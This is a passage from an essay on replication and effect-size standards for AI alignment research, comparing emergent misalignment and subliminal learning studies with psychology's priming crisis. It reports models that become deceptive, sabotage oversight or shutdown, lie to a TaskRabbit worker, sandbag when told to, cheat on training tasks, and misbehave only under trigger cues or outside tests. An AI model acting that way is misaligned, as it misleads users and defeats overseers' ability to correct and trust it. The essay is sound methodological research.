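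Training on insecure code, for example, gave these models an average rate of 0.00 on the standard questions but raised discrimination by 0.18. Someone using only the standard questions would have reported a failed replication.

The new figures for deception also need careful reading. Deception rose in every model, for example by 0.43 in Gemma 4 31B, but the scale measures the increase as a share of the largest increase possible. The original models already gave deceptive answers to 46% to 70% of the relevant items, so Gemma's 0.43 corresponds to an increase of between 13 and 23 percentage points.

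The average change was 0.57 for Ministral 3 14B but only 0.001 for Qwen3.8 27B. Ministral also lost nearly 7 points on tests of general ability, so some of its apparent misalignment may be lost competence. Qwen3.8 may have barely changed because the LoRA training didn't reach some components of its unusual architecture. The team trained each combination only once, so another seed could give a different ranking.

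The benchmark matters for judging how large the effect is and what the number measures. It also supports the claim that the effect exists, because the changes appeared outside the training subject and were nearly absent from the controls.

### How easily does a model recover?

Emergent misalignment is less worrying in practice if a little good data can repair it. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and trained it on secure code. After 35 training steps on little more than a hundred examples, the misalignment had almost disappeared. After the same number of steps on correct health advice, the misalignment rate was 0.5%.

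*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) shows how such a result can mislead. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The first round made the model misaligned, as in earlier studies. About 40 examples of safe advice were enough to realign it, and it stayed aligned through the second round of risky advice, so it appeared to have become immune.

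The team then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. The two datasets differed in length as well as content, so either could have caused the recovery. Once the team had made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and risky advice could make the recovered model misaligned again. (The paper documents the renewed misalignment better than the slower recovery.)

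The title suggests a stronger conclusion than the experiments support. The experiments cast doubt on claims about how quickly and permanently models recover, which matters for deployment, but Betley's original finding didn't depend on recovery. Rao and colleagues reproduced that finding and say their results don't mean the effect is absent. They also found no reliable link between misalignment and the sudden internal change that Turner's team had reported during training, which is relevant to what causes the misalignment. They tested one base model, and the length problem was in their own safe dataset, so someone would have to check the lengths of Wang's datasets before dismissing GPT-4o's recovery for the same reason.

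### What it means for deployed models

Developers rarely train a model on nothing but bad examples. Dubiński and colleagues, who include four of the original researchers, mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. This looks reassuring, since only 10% good data almost eliminated the effect.

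The team then added a system prompt telling the model to fill in a template and write its answer as a Python string. The questions were the same, but they now looked more like the training data.

| Share of insecure code | GPT-4o, standard questions | GPT-4o, Python format | GPT-4.1, Python format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% | 43.3% |

These figures are averages over three or more separately trained models for each mixture. The good data had mostly taught the models when not to misbehave. It worked better to train on the insecure code first and then on 10,000 good examples. This reduced GPT-4o's rate to 0.1% on the standard questions and 0.41% with the Python format, still above the original model's rate of zero.

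The same paper also revises one of the original controls. GPT-4.1 models trained on the educational dataset still did well on the standard questions, but when the team presented the questions as preparation for a class, 7.1% of their answers were misaligned. The rate stayed near zero for models trained on secure code. For the educational dataset, it was only 0.3% in GPT-4o, the model used in the original experiment. The educational control still supports the original result in GPT-4o, but it doesn't show that insecure code is harmless whenever the user asks for it.

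Saxena found that a model can learn this kind of condition without any good examples. The training data were all bad medical advice, but each request also told the model to put its answer between two tags. Misalignment was 0% to 1% on test questions without that instruction and 12.2% to 22.8% on questions with it.

These conditions differ from the ones psychologists proposed after failed replications, because the researchers predicted that cues from the training data would bring the misalignment back and could switch it on and off in the same model. Since the misalignment can depend on such cues, a clean result on the standard questions is weak evidence that a model is safe in every setting.

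It is harder to say how often this happens in real products. In the terms Gupta and colleagues propose, most of these studies provide evidence about behaviour, not about harm to users. Wang and colleagues trained models in a way that led them to cheat on real programming tasks. The models showed no broad misalignment on the usual test, but became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. Anthropic researchers, cited by Dubiński and colleagues, did find emergent misalignment after a model cheated in a production training setup. They reduced it substantially by telling the model during training that the cheating was allowed.

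Dubiński and colleagues tested this remedy, called inoculation prompting, in their own smaller experiments. It usually suppressed the bad behaviour in ordinary conversation, but prompts resembling the training instruction could bring it back. In one experiment, they inoculated ten GPT-4.1 models, differing only in training seed, against adopting Hitler's persona and kept the nine in which this worked. With a system prompt to be funny when roleplaying, some of these models never called themselves Hitler, while others did in up to 90% of their answers.

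## Standards for replication and effect size

Dubiński's inoculated models differed only in their training seed, yet some misbehaved far more than others, so anyone who had trained just one would have misjudged the recipe. Psychologists took about twenty years to settle on checks that catch errors of this kind, and alignment researchers can adopt most of them now. The record of both fields supports eight standards:

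1. An independent team repeats the original recipe, and then tries other model families.
2. Confidence intervals cover newly generated datasets and separate training runs.
3. The experiment includes a matched control and a baseline trained on harmless but unusual data.
4. Absolute rates appear beside a maximal positive control, the most blatant version of the manipulation.
5. The team fixes the outcome, judge and threshold in advance, and reports every trait it tried.
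6. Researchers can switch the effect on and off through its proposed cause.
7. Separate tests measure how strong the influence is and how well hidden it is.
8. The claim reaches no further than the models tested.

A team with a surprising first result should publish it without waiting to meet all eight standards, and say which ones it hasn't met.

### The original recipe first

A replication that changes the model can fail for reasons unrelated to the original claim. Van der Weijden and colleagues avoided this problem by starting with Cloud's code, which ran with little adaptation and left them more time to test new traits and a new model. Repeating the original method guards against flukes and errors peculiar to one laboratory. It also prevents later disputes over which change made the effect disappear.

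Training details can greatly affect whether a finding replicates. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models. The effect was concentrated in DeepSeek and Qwen models with more than 200 billion parameters, so the paper suggests that models below a certain size don't reliably develop it. Yet Turner's team had produced it in a model with half a billion parameters. Both findings may be correct, because stopping the training early usually prevented the misalignment while keeping over 90% of the model's performance on the intended task. A team that changes both the model and the training schedule can't tell which one explains a null result.

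Other people do most of the work. Replicators spend time on studies that earn little credit, and the original team has to release its code and data. The computing can be quick. Nief and colleagues report that an average experiment took just under an hour on one graphics processor, including generating the data, training the student and testing it. Five new datasets and five matched controls would therefore take about ten hours. Models with hundreds of billions of parameters need far more computing, and nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the GPT-4.1 experiments.

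Replicating an effect in a few model families doesn't justify a claim about language models in general. If an effect occurred in only half of all families, three families chosen at random would all show it one time in eight. Careful researchers name the models, the training method and any setting known to matter, such as the system prompt in subliminal learning, even if this makes the title less exciting. Van der Weijden and colleagues set a good example by describing their conclusions about where the effect generalises as suggestive, since they had added only one model family, one task and two kinds of preference.

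### Runs, controls and ceilings

*Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) shows why intervals have to account for variation between training runs. Training the model to answer in a certain style also made it give more stereotyped answers. With three different seeds, the increases were 1.24, 0.57 and 0.66 percentage points. Testing one of the trained models twice in the same session changed the result by only 0.013 points, about one-fiftieth of the gap between the largest and smallest increases. Retesting one model therefore could not have revealed how much the effect varied between runs. The paper reports the range and does not present any single run's figure as the effect.

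Teams that can't afford to repeat every condition can repeat some of them. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* estimates the variation between runs from the conditions with several seeds, then adds it to the uncertainty for conditions with only one. In simplified form, the standard error of a rate is

√(*q*² + *s*² / *k*)

where *q* is the standard error due to the choice of test questions, *s* is the standard deviation between runs and *k* is the number of runs. If *q* is 1 point and *s* is 4 points, a single run has a standard error of 4.1 points. An interval based on the questions alone would be about a quarter of the correct width. The method assumes that the unrepeated conditions vary as much as the repeated ones, which may be wrong if models trained on bad data vary more than their controls. For subliminal learning, each repetition should also use a newly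 generated dataset, since the choice of dataset matters more than the training seed.

Controls guard against a different mistake, attributing an effect to the wrong cause. *Position* describes a study in which models appeared to sabotage their own shutdown, as if to preserve themselves. Researchers later found that much of this behaviour came from ambiguous instructions and the incentive to finish the task. A control with clear instructions would have separated these explanations. In fine-tuning experiments, the control data should match the bad data in length and format, as Rao and colleagues' experience with answer lengths showed.

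The baseline trained on harmless but odd data shows how much misbehaviour any unusual fine-tuning would cause, which was around 5% in Gupta's experiments. Adding it to an experiment with one treatment and one control increases the number of runs by half. The team also has to decide which harmless data are odd enough, and critics may disagree with the choice.

Absolute rates are easy to report, and an odds ratio alone doesn't show how common a behavior is. The Qwen students that learned to express admiration for Donald Trump had an odds ratio in the thousands compared with their controls, but a rise from 0.001% to 1% would also give an odds ratio of about 1,000, and few users would notice a change that small.

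The maximal positive control takes almost as little effort, but it can't always show that an effect is implausibly large. If a model told to love owls names the owl as its favorite animal every time, the ceiling is 100%, and no result could exceed it. The control would still show that the test can detect a preference, which makes a null result in another model more informative.

### Choices made before the results

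*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) shows how much the choice of threshold can change a measured effect. The study compared misalignment rates before and after a form of further training in 75 runs, and counted an answer as misaligned if GPT-4o scored it below 30. Applying thresholds from 20 to 40 to the same answers gave average reductions in misalignment of 1.6 to 6.7 percentage points. At every threshold, at least 96% of the runs showed a reduction. A team that chose its threshold after seeing these results could have made the effect look about four times as large, but could hardly have reversed it. Fixing the threshold in advance prevents this, and reporting results at several thresholds shows readers how much the effect size depends on the choice.

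Even a simple word count involves such decisions. Nief and colleagues counted how often an answer contained the animal's name. Students of wolf-loving teachers often chose the wolverine, and students of dragonfly-loving teachers often chose bees. Neither answer counted, although each is close to the teacher's preference. Other rules would also be reasonable, so the team has to choose one before it knows which gives the stronger result.

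Researchers also need a rule for choosing traits. According to Van der Weijden and colleagues, the original work on subliminal learning doesn't specify how to choose traits beyond its animals and trees. For each new category, they asked the models for their preferences and picked two names that came up often, two that came up sometimes and two that came up rarely. They also tried to include people from different parts of the world. They admit that this still involved judgement, but anyone could write such a rule down in advance and report all six results.

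Psychology's strictest version of this standard is the registered report, which a journal accepts before anyone knows the results. The rates of positive results given earlier, 44% for registered reports and 96% for ordinary papers, come from Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), *An Excess of Positive Results*. They checked the first hypothesis in each paper, using 71 registered reports and a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that tested a hypothesis.

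Scheel and colleagues think the gap is plausibly due in part to less publication bias, fewer false positives or both. Researchers may also choose registered reports for claims they already doubt, so the gap may not measure the benefit of registration alone. The same caution applies to *Initial evidence that Registered Reports are associated with greater research rigor*, an observational study from the Center for Open Science in which reviewers rated registered reports above comparison articles on 19 criteria.

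A company may withdraw a model while researchers wait for a journal. Publishing a dated plan is faster, but it offers weaker protection in this field than in psychology. Few psychologists can secretly test 400 people before registering a study, whereas an alignment researcher can train a model in an hour, look at the result and then register the plan as if it had come first. A simple remedy is to commit to random seeds that nobody can know yet, such as the numbers from a public lottery draw a week later. The registered result then has to come from new runs, however many pilots the team has already done.

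### Finding the cause and testing whether it is hidden

Researchers can easily mistake something that accompanies a behaviour for its cause. Gupta's team tested probes, simple classifiers that other researchers had trained to detect deception from a model's internal activity. The probes often raised false alarms when a model was being openly sarcastic, playing a medieval peasant or translating someone else's lie. They had apparently learned what deceptive situations look like, so their success on the original examples was poor evidence about what makes a model deceive.

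A finding is more convincing when researchers test it by intervening on the model. *Position* cites work from 2024 that found a direction in the internal activity of several open models that seemed to make them refuse harmful requests. When the researchers removed this direction, the refusals disappeared, while scores on general ability tests hardly changed. The ability tests matter because a broken model would also stop refusing.

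Nief and colleagues did something similar for subliminal learning. When they copied internal activity from a student model that had acquired a preference into the original model, the original showed the preference too, even under a system prompt that normally suppressed it. They caution that parts of a model can interfere with one another, so other parts may also be able to produce an effect that disappears when one part is turned off. Experiments like these need specialist skills and access to the weights. With a closed model, outsiders can usually vary only the prompt and, if the company allows fine-tuning, the training data.

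Showing that a stimulus affects people doesn't show that they were unaware of it, so awareness needs its own test. In 1994 the BBC flashed faces for about 20 milliseconds during a programme in part of its network. *Brain representation of perceptual stimuli at different levels of awareness* (2022) points out that the study gave no information about whether some viewers could have seen the faces. Attempts to reproduce the results in a laboratory were inconclusive, so the study established neither that the faces influenced viewers nor that viewers were unaware of them.

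The test of whether people can identify the primes also has to be comparable to the test of whether the primes affect them. In a 2011 experiment with primes lasting 40 milliseconds, 16 of 21 people seemed unable to identify the primes, and the rest of the analysis found priming. Meyen and colleagues put both tests on a common scale and estimate a sensitivity of 0.10 for people's guesses about the primes and 0.14 for inferences from their reaction times. The difference is 0.04, with a standard error of 0.09, so there is no good evidence that reaction times were more sensitive to the primes than guesses were.

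For language models, researchers first have to say who the influence is hidden from, since an inspector who can't classify a single list of numbers may still detect a difference across thousands. In a good test, the inspector has everything a real inspector would have, including the model and a list of suspected traits. The team has to try seriously to disprove its own claim, and a failed search shows only that those methods found nothing.

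### Four claims compared

The table applies the standards to two claims about people and two about models. In the claims about people, a participant corresponds to a training run, and a different population or laboratory corresponds to a different model family.

| Standard | Old-age words and walking | Masked number priming | Subliminal learning | Emergent misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent repetition, then other families | Mostly failed, with one clear success in 2011 | Succeeded, at about half the original size | Succeeded for animals in some open models; nobody can repeat the GPT-4.1 tests | Succeeded with bad advice; insecure code is less reliable in open models |
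| Intervals over data and runs | Very wide, with 15 people per group | Adequate, with many trials per person | Mixed; some studies use one dataset per trait | Mixed; some studies train each model once |
| Matched control and harmless baseline | Neutral words, but doubts about experimenters' expectations | Same people with matching and conflicting primes | Numbers from an unprompted model | Good controls, but odd harmless data are rare |
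| Absolute rates and maximal control | Walking times, no maximal control | Times in milliseconds, with longer primes for comparison | Rates common, maximal control rare | Rates common, maximal control rare |
| Choices fixed and everything reported | No; failures stayed unpublished | Not in early work on masked words | No stated rule for choosing traits | Partly; judges and thresholds differ |
| Cause switches the effect | No reliable switch | Yes, timing | Yes, in open models | Yes, through internal features and prompt format |
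| Influence and hiddenness tested separately | Only questions afterwards | Yes; influence is clear, hiddenness disputed | Partly; hidden from readers, less certain for a whole dataset | Bad data are visible, but standard questions can miss the behaviour |
| Claim limited to what was tested | No | Yes, if limited to quick choices | Only if it names the model and settings | Only if it names the model and data |

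Counting the favourable cells would be misleading because the standards don't carry equal weight. The walking experiment had a control group and reported its times, but the failure of larger, better-designed studies to reproduce its result matters more. Masked number priming does poorly on hiddenness, but the effect on reaction times still holds, though we should describe it differently. Parts of a claim can also have different replication records. Independent teams have repeated the transfer of animal preferences, but an attempt to transmit misalignment in smaller models failed.

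### An older warning about apes

Attempts to teach language to apes in the 1960s and 1970s are another precedent. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares them with research on AI scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that people don't want. The most famous of the apes was Washoe, a chimpanzee who learned 132 signs and reportedly signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan.

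The excitement ended when the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded and counted the signs of another chimpanzee, Nim. Terrace found that the trainers had been prompting the right signs without realising it. One of Nim's "sentences" was 16 signs long, but in it he just asked for an orange over and over.

Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute think that many studies of scheming repeat the mistakes of that period. They say the studies rely on anecdotes, lack hypotheses and controls, have little theory behind them and describe their results in exaggerated terms. In one well-known anecdote, GPT-4 hired a worker through TaskRabbit and lied to get help with a test meant to keep out bots. People who repeat the story seldom mention that a researcher suggested the site and did the browsing.

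Critics have a similar complaint about a study in which models gave wrong answers to questions about dangerous subjects when told to, and right answers when told to answer correctly. The comparison shows that models follow instructions, but not that a model would hide its abilities without being told to.

Correcting these faults wouldn't have saved behavioural priming. Its researchers had control groups, statistical tests and a theory of how words influence action, but they lacked independent replication and a complete record of failures. The history of priming is therefore the better guide for experiments that already look rigorous, including most of those on subliminal learning and emergent misalignment. Summerfield and colleagues praise the original emergent misalignment study for testing carefully how far the behaviour generalised, and note that part of the analysis was preregistered.

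The ape research offers a lesson about interpretation that the eight standards don't cover. If a student model names owls in 60% of its answers, the result shows that its answers have changed. Saying that the model loves owls adds a claim about its inner life, which replicating the 60% figure can't support.

Summerfield and colleagues suggest a useful way to test more alarming descriptions of a model's behavior, which is to keep the experiment's structure and change its story. If a model has to choose between finishing its task and obeying an order to shut down, a researcher can give it equally contradictory instructions about which dessert to recommend. If the model wavers just as much over the dessert, the contradiction probably explains the shutdown result.

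### Where the comparison with psychology fails

Researchers can copy an open model exactly and look inside it, so they can settle disputes about it more conclusively than Bargh and Doyen could settle theirs. But psychologists can recruit thousands of people, while only a small number of major model families exist. Van der Weijden and colleagues found a clear effect in two families out of three. If those three were a random sample, the 95% interval for the share of susceptible families would run from about 21% to 94%. They aren't a random sample, and model families aren't fully independent, because developers use similar methods and overlapping text. Testing thousands of animals or prompts wouldn't narrow that interval. This limits claims about language models in general, but a company can still test directly whether its own model is affected.

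Language models also keep changing, so a replication on last year's model may establish that an effect existed without showing whether it occurs in the models people use now. Summerfield and colleagues concede that their comparison with chimpanzees fails on this point, because chimpanzees didn't gain new abilities every few months. They accept that requiring every possible control could delay a warning until it is much less useful, though they think the field currently favours speed too much.

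Psychologists have long had to consider that people in an experiment may guess what the researcher expects. Similarly, models may recognise that they are in a test. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests, although models that behaved well only because they recognised a test would be expected to do better there. The gap was largest in the models that most often misstated the test's purpose. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the test's true purpose changed its success rate substantially, and giving it a false purpose changed the rate in the opposite direction.

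This resembles a participant guessing the hypothesis more than one who merely knows that an experiment is under way. A small test by the forum author peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, is at most weak evidence against this. With a single added line saying that the environment was "part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour", Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 7% of attempts, down from 34%, while its predecessor's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. But the line also hints at what the benchmark is for, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of knowing about the evaluation. peralice measured this in one environment and calls the work very tentative.

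Psychologists can reduce the chance that participants guess a study's purpose by recruiting people who have never heard of it. This is harder with language models because a new model's training data may include the papers on emergent misalignment and their eight standard questions. Researchers can compensate by writing new questions for each replication and running the test with and without a statement of its purpose. If the statement changes the result, the rate of misaligned answers in the original test is a poor guide to ordinary use.

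### Acting before the evidence is in

Even a well-replicated result may not support the conclusion people draw from it. Gupta and colleagues distinguish three levels of evidence by the claims they support:

- **Behavioural** evidence shows how often a model does something in a given setting, as scored by a given method. An example is how often it agrees with a user's false belief.
- **Functional** evidence shows that the behaviour has a consistent effect in realistic use, such as misleading people. If the claim is about people, the study has to include people, since an LLM judge can't stand in for them.
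- **Causal-mechanistic** evidence shows why the behaviour occurs, through interventions that also test other explanations.

A study can provide evidence of a cause without showing any harm in use, so researchers don't have to establish the levels in order. Gupta and colleagues suggest that behavioural evidence can justify monitoring, further research or a note in a model's documentation, and that functional evidence strengthens the case for restrictions. They reserve causal evidence for safety arguments that have to hold in new conditions.

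The levels describe the kind of claim, though, not how likely it is to be true. Bargh's walking experiment would arguably have counted as causal evidence, because his team assigned the old-age words at random and measured what followed, yet it misled people for years. Decisions should therefore depend on both the kind of evidence and how well it meets the standards for replication.

The main objection to these standards is that waiting for good evidence can be dangerous. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) points out that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more research to delay regulation. It also argues that the available evidence is biased, because companies disclose selectively and some harms are hard to measure. A good safety record can also give false comfort, as with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which had flown nine times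 without disaster before it exploded in 1986.

Casper and colleagues separate rules about what developers may do from rules about how they do it. Limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone a ban on some use of AI, but it is also a reason to require developers to register their models, assess risks, let outsiders check those assessments and report incidents, because such rules produce the missing evidence. Critics may object that paperwork burdens companies and leads to stricter rules later. Casper's team replies that large developers have already promised to do much of this, and that stricter rules would follow only if the new information persuaded policymakers. Requiring developers to keep withdrawn models available to outside researchers would directly help replication, though it isn't among the team's 15 proposals.

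This is a strong case for acting early, but not for overstating the evidence. A simple calculation shows the difference. If a precaution costs *C* and fully prevents a harm of size *H* that will occur with probability *p*, it is worth taking when

*p* > *C* / *H*

Delaying a product for a week might cost $1 million and, if a finding is true, prevent $50 million in harm. The delay is then worthwhile if the finding has more than a 2% chance of being true. A company that puts the chance at 10% should delay, and should also say that the finding is probably false.

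Summerfield and colleagues warn that judging evidence by how much is at stake encourages groupthink and confirmation bias. Gupta and colleagues accept that people must sometimes act on uncertain evidence, but object to describing it as settled. A safety team that treats every 10% possibility as a fact can't decide which to work on first, and each false alarm makes the next warning easier to dismiss.

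These considerations suggest three grades of evidence, with a response for each:

| Evidence | Response it justifies |
|---|---|
| One team finds the effect in several runs, with a matched control | **Follow-up:** pay for an independent replication and monitor current models for the behaviour |
| An independent team repeats it with new data and scoring fixed in advance | **Disclosure:** describe the effect and its known conditions in the documentation of models that may be affected |
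| Tests also find it in the model and setting in use, with harmful consequences | **Change in deployment:** restrict the use, retrain the model or delay the release |

Developers who see a failure in their own model should disclose it straight away, as *Position* would allow, because they don't have to generalise from someone else's model. Precautions that are easy to take and reverse also needn't wait for the usual grade of evidence. For example, the evidence that one model can pass a preference for an animal to another through lists of numbers gives a developer choosing between two equally good teacher models a reason to avoid the one that shares its student's starting weights, though it doesn't justify a ban on training models on each other's output. Richer text may still carry traits between unrelated models.
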